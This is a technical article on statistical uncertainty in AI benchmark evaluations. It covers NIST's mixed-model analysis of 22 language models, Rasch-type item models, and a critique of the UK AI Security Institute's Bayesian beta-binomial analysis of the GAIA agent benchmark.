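Thresholds such as 1.96 are based on the assumption that an average of many scores follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should stop relying on this assumption for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true accuracies. At 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it less often. On real benchmarks of 15 and 20 items, some systems got everything right or everything wrong, in which case the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero.

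For a single score, they recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard correction for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval. With a flat prior and S successes in N items, the posterior for the true accuracy is a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. If a system gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts, the normal approximation gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while this posterior gives a 95% interval from 0.03% to 3.6%. For clustered and paired data, they found that only Bayesian intervals from models that matched the data's structure had accurate coverage at every sample size they tried.

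Their main simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat. They drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior, which gives a Bayesian interval the correct average coverage by construction. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal ones. They also agree that the normal approximation works well with thousands of items, the situation Miller mostly had in mind.

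The normal approximation is safe for comparing the six systems on all 1,497 items, because a typical pair disagreed on about 360 of them. It would not be safe for ranking the systems within each subject, where a pair would disagree on only about 26 of an average 107 items. The 14 subjects are also too few clusters for the usual clustered standard error.

Rare outcomes can cause the same failure in a very large evaluation. Suppose an updated system gives harmful answers to 3 of 2,000 prompts, and the old version gave none. The normal approximation puts this gap at 3/√3, or 1.7 standard errors, with p = 0.08. The exact sign test gives p = 0.25, because the two versions differ on only three prompts, and three fair coin tosses all land on the same side a quarter of the time.

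## NIST's mixed-model analysis of 22 language models

The sample sizes calculated for MMLU-Pro assumed that its questions represent a larger pool of similar ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based its report NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), on the same assumption. The report analyses simulated data and the answers of 22 language models to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which consists of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, which contains MMLU questions in many languages. Its main tool is a logistic mixed model, a type of generalized linear mixed model.

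### Two meanings of accuracy

Evaluators usually report one accuracy figure, the share of correct answers. Keller and colleagues distinguish two estimands that this figure can be used to estimate. If pᵢ is the probability that the system answers question i correctly, *benchmark accuracy* is the average of pᵢ over the n questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is the average over the wider population of similar questions.

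The observed share of correct answers is a reasonable estimate of both, but its error differs. As with the gap between A and B in the first section, only attempt noise remains when the questions are fixed. With K attempts per question:

error² for benchmark accuracy = V(attempt)/(nK)

error² for generalized accuracy = V(question)/n + V(attempt)/(nK)

V(question) is the variance of pᵢ between questions, and V(attempt) is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the n results divided by √n, includes both. It is correct for generalized accuracy with one attempt per question. For benchmark accuracy it is too large, because it includes variation in difficulty between questions, even though the questions are the same in every repetition.

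Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, about the size of GPQA-Diamond, and a system has a generalized accuracy of 77.5%, a question variance of 0.062 and an attempt variance of 0.112. These invented values follow from an example below. The 95% intervals extend this far to each side of the estimate:

| Attempts per question | Benchmark accuracy (points) | Generalized accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
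| 1 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| unlimited | 0 | 3.4 |

Calculating the 4.6 requires at least two attempts per question, because an evaluator cannot separate the two variances with only one. If the system passes a question on a fraction q of K attempts, q(1 − q) × K/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the attempt variance for that question. Averaging these estimates over the questions gives V(attempt).

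NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, includes a chart of GPQA-Diamond results that shows the same pattern. For benchmark accuracy, the simple formula gives much wider intervals than a method that separates the two sources of variance. For generalized accuracy, the simple formula's intervals are valid, repeated attempts make them narrower, and the mixed model narrows them further. The accuracy estimates hardly differ between methods.

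Some pairs of systems can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose two systems like the one above each make eight attempts at each of the 200 questions, and the system×item variance is 0.03. The formula for a paired gap in the first section gives a standard error of 1.2 points if the questions are fixed and 2.1 points if they are a sample. An observed gap of three points has p = 0.01 in the first case and p = 0.15 in the second. Both p-values are correct, because the better system is better on these 200 questions but may be so only because of which questions the benchmark's writers included.

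The minimum detectable effect is 3.3 points for benchmark accuracy and 5.9 points for generalized accuracy. About 22 attempts per question would make a two-point gap in benchmark accuracy detectable. With 200 questions, the minimum detectable effect for generalized accuracy cannot fall below 4.9 points, however many attempts are made per question.

I expect most readers of a benchmark score have generalized accuracy in mind, but it has a weakness that no formula can fix. Benchmark writers invent and select their questions rather than drawing them at random from a list of all similar questions, so the "population" is whatever the same process would have produced if it had continued.

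### The logistic mixed model and the Rasch model

In its simplest form, a logistic mixed model for several systems and a shared set of questions is:

logit(p) = θ + b, with b drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Here p is the probability that a given system answers a given question correctly, θ is the system's ability (a fixed effect), and b is the question's easiness (a random effect). This is the first section's general equation, written on the logit scale without rater or system×item terms.

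Test theorists call the same equation the Rasch model, after the statistician who published it in 1960 to separate people's ability from the difficulty of test questions. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies it to benchmarks by treating language models as the test takers. School testers often treat the pupils as a random sample and the questions as fixed, because many pupils sit one test. A benchmark evaluator is usually interested in particular systems, and so treats the systems as fixed and the questions as the random sample. The later section on experiments with people covers whether systems could also count as a random sample.

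*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that many benchmarks publish only the number of correct answers, and derives the Rasch model from the conditions under which that number is an adequate summary of ability. The model is restrictive because it gives the more able system a better chance on every question. If system A has ability 2 and system B has ability 1, A's odds of success are always 2.7 times B's. On a question of average difficulty, A succeeds 88% of the time and B 73%. On one that is two logits harder, the figures are 50% and 27%. The model therefore cannot represent B doing better than A on a question that only B saw in training.

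Two extensions relax this assumption. The two-parameter model gives each question a *discrimination*, which sets how sharply success on it rises with ability. LSIRM, the method in *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions*, places systems and questions as points in a shared space, and a system has a better chance on questions closer to it. Two systems with the same overall ability can therefore have different chances on the same question under LSIRM, but not under the two-parameter model.

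### Ability on the typical question and average accuracy

Converting a model's ability θ back to a percentage with the inverse logit gives its success rate on a question of average difficulty, not its average success rate over all questions.

A system with ability 2 answers the typical question correctly 88% of the time. If the questions' easiness has a standard deviation of 2 logits, the system's logit is 0 on a question one standard deviation harder, a success rate of 50%, and 4 on a question one standard deviation easier, a success rate of 98%. The success rate falls 38 points on the harder question but rises only 10 on the easier one, because it cannot exceed 100%. Averaged over the whole bell curve of easiness, accuracy is 77.5%, more than ten points below the figure for the typical question. This is the system in the table of intervals above.

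The analyst calculates generalized accuracy from a fitted model by drawing many values of b from the estimated distribution, converting each θ + b to a probability, and averaging the probabilities. A common shortcut is to divide θ by √(1 + 0.346σ²) and convert the result to a probability, which here gives 78.5%. For benchmark accuracy, the analyst uses the estimated b of each actual question instead of random draws.

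Differences between systems need the same treatment. When question difficulty has a spread of 2 logits, a gain that raises success on a typical question from 50% to 52% raises average accuracy by only 1.2 points, because many questions are so easy or so hard that a small gain in ability barely changes the success rate on them. Reporting the 2-point gain as the gain in average accuracy would overstate it by about two thirds.

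### Where the narrower intervals come from

The mixed model makes intervals for generalized accuracy narrower by assuming more about the questions. Similarly, suppose we measure the heights of 200 adults to estimate what share of the population is taller than 165 centimetres. We can count the people above that height, or use the mean and standard deviation of the heights to calculate the share from a bell curve. If the true share is 84%, the standard error is 2.6 points for counting and 2.1 points for the bell curve, which uses each person's height rather than only whether they are taller than 165 centimetres. But if heights do not follow a bell curve, the bell-curve estimate can be wrong however many people we measure.

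A system's own results cannot show whether a question it always passes is slightly or extremely easy for it. The results of the 21 other systems can, if each question is equally difficult for all the systems. The mixed model's gain in precision over averaging therefore depends on this assumption and on difficulty following a bell curve. The gain is largest when a system nearly always passes or nearly always fails each question. In the example with a spread of 2 logits, the interval would shrink by only about 2%, even if the other systems' results revealed every question's difficulty exactly.

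The second assumption can make the interval for a gap between two systems too narrow. If individual questions favour or disfavour a system by one logit on average, sampling 200 of them adds at least √(2/200), or 0.1 logits, to the standard error of the difference in ability. This is about as much as the noise from eight attempts per question, and a model without a system×item term omits it.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) illustrates the danger of leaving out random slopes. Expert scientists judged individual comments in human and AI reviews of journal papers. A paired analysis of per-paper averages found a difference in correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2 with p = 0.046. A logistic mixed model of the individual comments gave p < 0.001, which the paper attributes to greater statistical power. Power may explain part of the change, but the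 model has a random intercept for each paper and no random slope for the reviewer, so it assumes that the difference between the reviewers is the same on every paper. If that difference varies, the smaller p-value is partly a product of the assumption. Barr and colleagues warned about the same omission in psychology experiments.

### Checking the assumptions

NIST acknowledges that mixed models rely on more assumptions than simple averages, but says they also provide some ways to check those assumptions, which can reveal problems in a benchmark. A posterior predictive check is safer than plotting the estimated item difficulties to see whether they form a bell curve. Partial pooling pulls extreme estimates towards the shape the model assumes, so the plot can look like a bell curve even when the true difficulties don't follow one.

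Correlations between questions can also help find faulty ones. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* proves that, under the Rasch model, success on one question should correlate positively with success on any other and with the total score. A wrong answer key can reverse this, because strong systems give the true answer and are marked wrong, while weaker ones sometimes choose the official answer by mistake. Negative correlations therefore flag questions for a person to inspect, though a valid question on an unusual topic could also produce them.

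The equation above does not account for guessing. Its predicted success rate falls towards zero as questions get harder, but in "Formal Fallacies", a BIG-Bench Hard task that involves classifying arguments as valid or invalid, a system can be right half the time by guessing. Adding a minimum success rate to the model would correct this, but that rate would have to be set or estimated.

The equation also assumes *local independence*, which means that results on different questions are unrelated once ability and difficulty are known. Translations of one question, as in a multilingual benchmark, violate this assumption if the analyst enters them as separate questions. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) gives each translated question a single difficulty across all languages and each system a separate ability in every language. Difficulty then cancels when one compares a system's results in two languages.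 However, a poor translation that makes a question harder to understand will make the system look weaker in that language.

### Chemistry questions and difficulty labels

The fitted model also estimates each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that chemistry questions were harder for the 22 systems than physics or biology questions. Generalized accuracy therefore depends on the mix of subjects in the imagined population of questions. If chemistry questions were one logit harder than the others in the running example, accuracy would be 65% on chemistry and 77.5% elsewhere. A population with ten percentage points more chemistry would then lower the overall score by 1.3 points, which is as large as many of the gaps between neighbouring systems on a leaderboard.

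The question writers' difficulty labels did little to predict how hard the questions were for the models. Questions labelled "undergrad - hard", "grad - hard" and "expert" had nearly the same median difficulty, though difficulty varied most among the undergraduate questions and least among the expert ones. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Deciding between these explanations would require human answers to the same questions. Either way, the labels are a poor substitute for measured difficulty when choosing a smaller set of questions.

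### Two tasks with the same average

A group of the tested systems averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Formal Fallacies" and "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables of data). NIST found that the systems were more consistent on each penguin question than on each "Formal Fallacies" question, but the penguin questions differed more from one another.

These two findings are connected because the variance between questions and the variance within them add up to a fixed total. For a single system that averages 83%, that total is 0.83 × 0.17, or 0.141, so if one part is larger, the other must be smaller. If the system always passes 83% of the questions and always fails the rest, all the variance is between questions. If it has an 83% chance of passing every question, all the variance is within them. The penguin task is closer to the first extreme than the fallacies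 task is.

With 100 questions and one attempt each, the standard error of generalized accuracy is 3.8 points whether the variance is entirely between questions or entirely within them. Ten attempts per question leave it at 3.8 points in the first case and reduce it to 1.2 in the second. A small pilot with a few attempts per question can therefore show whether to spend the rest of a budget on new questions or on more attempts.

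The split also matters to users. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on tests of 14 models with five runs per task. It points out that developers can target failures that recur on a fixed set of tasks, but not failures that fall on different tasks in each run. Its signatories want evaluators to report this variation between runs alongside accuracy.

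### Official guidance on reporting

The Princeton comment responded to a second NIST document, AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for running benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, it recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and keep their claims within the benchmark's scope. Princeton University quotes the draft as naming the same two sources of variation as AI 800-3: the randomness of the system's answers and the hypothetical sampling of questions. The draft also suggests publishing results for each item as well as averages, which would let other researchers calculate paired differences or fit a mixed model.

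The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* makes similar recommendations for outside evaluators. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document recommends making several attempts per item, choosing the number of items with a power analysis where possible, reporting uncertainty, and keeping full logs of outputs from the system and any LLM judge. It notes that answers can vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests, so repeats are still needed at that setting.

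To keep evaluators from tuning prompts on the questions they later report results on, NIST proposes using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, which makes small effects harder to detect. If the final evaluation used 50 of the 200 questions in the running example, the interval for generalized accuracy would widen from ±3.8 to ±7.6 points. NIST calls the proposed split a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items matters more. An evaluator looking for a gap of a few points would do better to tune on a small set and keep most of the questions for the test.

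## The UK AI Security Institute's Bayesian analysis of an agent benchmark

NIST's mixed model assumes that question difficulty follows a bell curve. This assumption is less plausible for agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Agents often pass every attempt at one task and fail every attempt at another, and each attempt can be expensive. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, proposed Bayesian mixed-effects models for such data. The institute is a government body that tests advanced AI, and its HiBayES software fits these models to logs from its evaluation tool, Inspect.

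Their main example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks that its makers sorted into easy, medium and hard. They ask whether systems succeed more often with higher reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a system works through a problem before it answers.

| System | Reasoning effort | Attempts | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | varied | 4,632 | 28 |
| o3-mini | varied | 4,664 | 28 |
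| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | none | 1,565 | 9 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | none | 789 | 5 |

The plan was ten attempts per task for each system and setting, and the total came to 11,650. The equation for the success probability p is:

logit(p) = system + difficulty level + γ × effort + task

The coefficient γ is the effect of effort and has a separate value for each system at each difficulty level. The statistical model treats effort as a number from 1 (none) to 4 (high), so it assumes that every step up changes the log-odds by the same amount.

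### Tasks that a system always passes or always fails

On most GAIA tasks, the success rate was either 0 or 1. A binomial distribution with one success probability shared by all tasks cannot produce this pattern. If every task had p = 0.5, a system would get 0 or 10 successes in ten attempts on only 0.2% of tasks (2 × 0.5¹⁰).

Luettgau and colleagues therefore use a *beta-binomial* likelihood, which works in two stages. Each combination of system, task and effort level gets its own success probability θ from a Beta distribution, and the attempts then succeed or fail with probability θ. The probability of s successes in K attempts is:

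P(s) = C(K, s) × B(s + α, K − s + β) / B(α, β), with α = pφ and β = (1 − p)φ

C(K, s) is the number of ways to arrange s successes among K attempts, and B is the beta function. The average of θ is still p, and φ sets how closely the values of θ cluster around it. When φ is large, the distribution is almost a plain binomial. When α and β are both below 1, most values of θ lie near 0 or 1. Two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 1/(φ + 1).

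*Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes benchmarks in general as this kind of two-stage process, and Wang found that a Beta distribution fits the success probabilities on common benchmarks well.

The paper leaves out posterior predictive checks, but a simple one can be done by hand using the share of tasks with 0 or 10 successes in ten attempts. With α = β = 0.5, the probability of ten successes is (0.5/1) × (1.5/2) × … × (9.5/10), or 17.6%. Zero successes are equally likely, so the beta-binomial predicts 35% of tasks at these extremes. In simulated sets of 165 tasks, this is about 58 tasks, usually between 46 and 70, while the binomial predicts fewer than one. More than half of the GAIA tasks were at the extremes, so the beta-binomial with α = β = 0.5 also predicts too few. Setting both parameters to 0.15 would raise the prediction to 68%. A full check would draw the parameters from the posterior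 instead of setting them by hand.

Published totals from another benchmark allow a check on real data. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave ten systems four passes at finding each of 95 known software security flaws, under two conditions. Of the 1,900 combinations of system, flaw and condition, about 47% had no successes and 20% had four. A single pass succeeded about 36% of the time, and a binomial with that rate for every combination predicts that only 18% would have either zero or four successes. A beta-binomial with the same average and φ = 0.7 predicts 46% with none and 19% with four. The value of φ was chosen to fit, but that single value closely matches both percentages.

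The correlation also limits how much repeated attempts add. With α = β = 0.15, two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.77. Ten attempts at one task therefore provide as much information about average accuracy on similar tasks as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.77) ≈ 1.3 attempts at different tasks.

Ignoring this correlation can make results look far too certain. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which models repeated ratings by language models, binomial intervals were about twelve times narrower than beta-binomial ones on one dataset. The beta-binomial was better, but on a harder dataset its interval still missed the true rate of wrongly accepted answers in 43% of settings. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) found the same two peaks in the number of correct judgements by groups of language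 models. Under a binomial model, majority votes would become steadily more accurate as the group grows, but the actual error rate stayed level.

### Priors for the spread between tasks

The average effects in the GAIA model have bell-curve priors with a standard deviation of about one logit. The spreads have half-normal priors, which are the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero:

| Spread between | Scale of the half-normal prior | 95% of the prior lies below |
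|---|---|---|
| systems | 0.5 logits | 0.98 logits |
| tasks | 0.5 logits | 0.98 logits |
| difficulty levels | 0.1 logits | 0.20 logits |

The last prior is surprisingly tight. Near 50%, a spread of 0.2 logits is about five percentage points, a small difference to expect between tasks labelled easy and hard. A simpler example in the same paper uses a prior with the same scale for the spread between coding and reasoning benchmarks, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the two, 47% and 84%, are 1.8 logits apart. Data from thousands of items easily outweigh such a prior, but data from a few dozen may not.

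The prior for φ has a mean of 10, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.09 between attempts. About 10% of its probability is below 1, where the distributions are U-shaped. Luettgau and colleagues recommend *prior predictive checks*, in which the analyst simulates data from the priors alone and checks whether the data look plausible. For GAIA, such a check would show how rarely the binomial version generates a task that a system always passes.

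### Sampling and convergence checks

The software estimates the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves towards plausible values. Luettgau and colleagues run four separate chains. In each, they discard the first 2,000 steps, which tune the sampler, and keep the next 2,000 to 4,000.

They also write the random effects in a *non-centred* form. To get a task effect, the sampler draws a value z from a standard normal distribution and multiplies it by σ, rather than drawing the effect directly from a distribution with spread σ. The statistical model is the same, but the sampler works better when σ may be close to zero.

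The analyst then checks that the chains have converged on the same distribution:

- Divergences are steps where the numerical calculation broke down, which suggests that the sampler is missing part of the posterior. There should be few or none.
- R̂ compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and should be close to 1.00. If four chains each have a variance of 1, but three have a mean of 0 and the fourth a mean of 1, R̂ is about √1.25, or 1.12.
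- The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. The paper asks for at least 4,000, at which point sampling error in a posterior mean is 1.6% of the posterior standard deviation.
- Trace plots show the value of a parameter at each step. The chains should overlap in a dense band without drifting.

The GAIA equation may be harder to sample than necessary because it has separate averages for systems, difficulty levels and tasks. Raising one average and lowering another by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, so only the priors constrain how their total is split. This should have little effect on γ.

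Passing these checks means that the sampler worked properly for the specified model. A plain binomial model could pass all of them and still predict almost no tasks with extreme success rates.

### The effects for o1 and o3-mini

For o3-mini, γ was positive at all three difficulty levels, and every 95% credible interval excluded zero. For o1, this was true for easy and medium tasks but not for hard ones. Luettgau and colleagues report that o3-mini seemed to benefit slightly more than o1. They conclude that high effort helps o3-mini, especially on hard tasks, but that its cost may be harder to justify for o1, for which it was "not effective on hard tasks".

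The last conclusion goes too far, because an interval that includes zero may also include a useful gain. The variance formula from the first section can be used to estimate roughly how small an effect the design could detect. Suppose 30 of the tasks are hard, each has ten attempts at both effort levels, and the average attempt variance is 0.058, as in the beta-binomial with α = β = 0.15. Suppose also that the benefit of effort varies between tasks, with a variance component of 0.02 (an invented figure). The standard error of the gap between two effort levels is then 4.1 percentage points, and the minimum detectable effect is 11.6 points, or 5.0 points if all 165 tasks are used.

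The comparison between the two systems has a similar problem. Suppose the effect on hard tasks is 0.40 logits for o3-mini and 0.20 for o1, each with a posterior standard deviation of 0.15. Only o3-mini's interval excludes zero. But the difference between the two effects is 0.20, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.62, and the probability that o3-mini benefits more is only 83%.

The paper also describes the effects for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview as not different from zero. Both models ran only without reasoning, so the data contain no information about how more effort would affect them, and their estimates of γ come mainly from the prior.

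The effects are also in logits. Luettgau and colleagues describe reasoning effort as equally effective for o1 on easy and medium tasks, but a gain of 0.4 logits raises a success rate of 50% by 10 percentage points and a rate of 90% by only 3. Readers need the effects in percentage points to weigh the gain against the cost of the extra reasoning.

### Comparing statistical models by WAIC

Luettgau and colleagues also test for an effect of effort by comparing the predictive accuracy of three statistical models. They use the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data. For each row of data, such as o1's successes on one task at one effort level, the analyst finds the probability of the observed count in every posterior draw. Then:

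WAIC = Σ log(average probability) − Σ variance of the log-probability

The averages and variances are over posterior draws, and the sums are over rows. The second term penalizes flexibility, because a model with many free parameters will match the observed data better than it predicts new data. Some software multiplies the result by −2, but on the scale used here, higher is better.

The beta-binomial with effort had a better WAIC than both a binomial with effort and a "null" binomial without it. The paper presents this as evidence that effort matters. But the beta-binomial and the null differ in both the likelihood and the effort term, so comparing them cannot show which one improved the WAIC. Comparing the two binomials isolates the effort term, but both treat ten attempts at a task as independent, which exaggerates the evidence for any effect. A beta-binomial without effort would have been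 the right null model.

The WAIC values may also not be comparable, because the printed equation for the null model combines the attempts at all effort levels into one row, while the other two equations keep a row for each level. Suppose p is 0.8 and a system succeeds 7 times out of 10 at low effort and 9 out of 10 at high effort. The log-probabilities of the two counts add up to −2.9, but the log-probability of the combined count, 16 out of 20, is −1.5. Combining rows therefore improves the score without improving any prediction. If the fits followed the printed equations, this would have favoured the null model, which still lost the comparison.

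WAIC also depends on what counts as new data. Here it estimates how well the statistical model predicts further attempts by these systems at these 165 tasks, because the model includes an estimated effect for each task. To estimate how well the model predicts results on new tasks, the analyst would refit it without any data from some tasks, then predict the results on those tasks.

### Whether the tight prior caused the misfit

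The paper says that the rejected binomial does not estimate a separate success probability for each task. Its printed equation, however, contains the same task effect as the beta-binomial. If tasks differ enough, a binomial with a task effect can also produce many results at the extremes. For tasks centred on 50%, the expected share with 0 or 10 successes in ten attempts is:

| Standard deviation between tasks (logits) | Share at 0 or 10 |
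|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 6.5 | 67% |

The prior on the spread of task effects puts 95% of its probability below 0.98 logits, so it could have made the estimated spread too small. With 165 tasks, this is unlikely to be the main cause. If the tasks' true log-odds had a standard deviation of 4 and the data determined each one precisely, the most probable spread under this prior would be 3.5 logits, which still leaves many tasks at the extremes. There were about 70 attempts per task across all systems, so most task effects should be fairly well determined. The prior would pull estimates in more strongly for tasks that every system always passed, because the data set no upper limit on how easy those tasks are. Refitting the binomial model with a prior several times wider would show whether the prior was the main cause.

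A more likely cause is that each task has a single effect shared by all systems. Suppose two systems have the same average, but one passes a certain task in all ten attempts and the other fails it in all ten. With a shared task effect, the binomial has to give both systems a success probability near 50%, which gives the two results together a probability of about one in a million. A beta-binomial with α = β = 0.5 gives them a probability of 3%, because each system has its own θ, so a handful of such tasks could decide the WAIC comparison.

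*HoF-Bench* provides evidence of this kind of difference between systems. Four passes by the strongest system found 65 of the 95 flaws, while one pass by each of the four leading systems found 68 on average. If the same flaws were easy for every system, replacing three of the strongest system's passes with passes by weaker systems should have lowered the total.

Other benchmarks also need more than a task effect. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek started from a Bayesian version of the Rasch model and found that a beta-binomial version fitted much better on both AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the agent benchmark Toolathlon. The ranking of systems barely changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but the standard approaches substantially understated the uncertainty.

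The alternative is to keep the binomial and add the system×task term from the first section's general equation. The GAIA beta-binomial draws a new θ for every effort level, so o1's particular strength on task 17 at low effort does not carry over to high effort. If such strengths persist, the model treats one deviation as several independent ones and understates the uncertainty of gaps between systems. A persistent strength should also cancel when the analyst compares one system's effort levels on the same task, but independent draws do not cancel, so the intervals for γ, the effect of effort, may be wider than necessary.

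### Error bars of different lengths

Luettgau and colleagues argue that conventional error bars are too narrow and invite overconfidence. Their example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance in two domains. In their plots, the conventional bars extend one standard error each side of the score, while the Bayesian bars are 95% intervals. Conventional 95% intervals would be 1.96 times as wide as the conventional bars shown. For coding, the standard error is √(0.47 × 0.53/1,257), or 1.4 percentage points.

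| Domain | Items | Score (%) | One standard error each way | Conventional 95% interval | Bayesian 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1,257 | 47 | 45.6–48.4 | 44.2–49.8 | 44–49 |
| Reasoning | 6,768 | 84 | 83.6–84.4 | 83.1–84.9 | 83–85 |

The two kinds of interval nearly coincide when both have 95% coverage. In another example, the paper attributes the wider Bayesian intervals to the "shrinkage" that partial pooling causes, but shrinkage by itself makes intervals narrower because it adds information from other groups.

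The paper also says a t-test would require padding the smaller domain with extra values or discarding data from the larger one. This is true only of a paired test, which does not apply here because coding items don't pair naturally with reasoning items. An unpaired test works with unequal numbers of items.

The disagreement about overall performance comes from the choice of estimand. Averaging over all items gives 78%, because most items test reasoning, while averaging the two domain scores gives 65.5%, which is close to the Bayesian estimate. An evaluator can weight the domains equally without a Bayesian analysis, and the resulting average for these two domains has a standard error of 0.7 points.

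These samples are large enough for the normal approximation. With 15 or 20 items, Bayesian intervals have the advantage that Bowyer and colleagues measured.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

The paper gives three rules for comparing two systems. The systems differ if their 95% intervals do not overlap, and they are equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely within the wider one. If the intervals overlap only partly, the result is inconclusive. *Don't Pass@𝑘*, another Bayesian framework for evaluations, also declares a difference only when intervals do not overlap.

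Intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference. If two independent scores have the same standard error, s, their 95% intervals overlap until the gap between the scores exceeds 3.92s. But the gap has a standard error of √2 × s, so it is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 2.77s. Requiring no overlap therefore amounts to testing at the 0.6% level instead of 5%, and an evaluator needs about two thirds more data to keep the same power.

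The loss is greater when both systems answer the same items. On MMLU-Pro, the separate 95% intervals for Mistral-7B-v0.1 (26.8% to 31.4%) and Yi-6B (23.1% to 27.5%) overlap, although the paired test gives p = 0.003.

The rule for equivalence is worse, because it is easier to satisfy with less data. Suppose one system scores 60% on 1,000 items and another 50% on 20 items. Their intervals run from 57% to 63% and from 28% to 72%. The first lies within the second, so the systems count as equivalent under the rule, but the data are compatible with anything from a 32-point lead for the first system to a 12-point lead for the second. If both systems had 1,000 items, the intervals would be about equally wide, and one could lie within the other only if the scores were almost identical. An equivalence test avoids this problem by setting in advance how large a difference counts as negligible.

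The analyst can answer both questions from the posterior of the difference, which requires no further sampling. Each posterior draw contains values for both systems. The analyst converts these to success rates and subtracts the second system's rate from the first's, which gives thousands of draws of the difference. The share of draws above zero is the probability that the first system is better. If the margin for a negligible difference is three percentage points, the share within three points of zero is the probability that the difference is negligible. Subtracting within each draw preserves any correlation between the systems that the statistical model includes.

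### Partial pooling and multiple comparisons

According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary page for *HiBayES*, the method can compare many systems or benchmarks "without requiring statistical adjustments". The paper's reason is that a single statistical model estimates all the parameters at once. This reason cannot be sufficient, because the regression on six language models also estimated every system at once, and its 15 comparisons still needed correction.

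Partial pooling can do some of the work of a correction. Suppose the true effects are draws from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ, and each estimate has standard error s. Pooling multiplies the estimate by τ²/(τ² + s²), and the 95% credible interval excludes zero only if:

|estimate| > 1.96 × s × √(1 + s²/τ²)

When τ equals s, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.77 standard errors. When τ is half of s, it rises to 4.4. If most effects appear to be close to zero, the estimate of τ will be small and isolated large results will shrink heavily. If τ is much larger than s, the results will barely be adjusted.

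The GAIA effects are in the second situation because the equation, as printed, gives each γ its own average, with a prior standard deviation of one logit. The effects do not share an average estimated from the data, so a small effect for o1 does little to lower the estimate for o3-mini. If a typical standard error is 0.15 logits, an estimate must be 1.98 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, for its interval to exclude zero. If effort had no effect, the chance that at least one of the six intervals for o1 and o3-mini excluded zero would be about 25%, assuming independent estimates. Five of the six excluded zero, all in the positive direction, which is far more than chance would explain. This objection therefore does not undermine the finding that effort helps, but claims about a single system at a single difficulty level are more vulnerable to it.

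Even proper pooling relies on the effects resembling draws from one distribution. A system that is truly exceptional among twenty similar ones will have its estimate pulled towards theirs. Pooling also does not guarantee a limit on the family-wise error rate. A Bayesian analyst can instead report the share of posterior draws in which every claim on a list is true. If five independent claims are each 97.5% probable, the probability that all five are true is 88%.

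### Four methods compared with little data

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares the hierarchical Bayesian model from HiBayES with three other methods. "Naive" confidence intervals treat all results as independent. An item-level bootstrap repeatedly resamples individual items and recalculates the score, while a cluster bootstrap does the same with whole groups of related results. The comparison covers question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark. For the agent benchmark, it also tests the effect of having less data.

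The two methods that ignore the grouping gave biased estimates, which could make systems look significantly different when they were not. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed. The Bayesian estimates were less biased on the question-answering benchmarks and the most stable on the agent benchmark. For the effect of reasoning, they were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap estimates.

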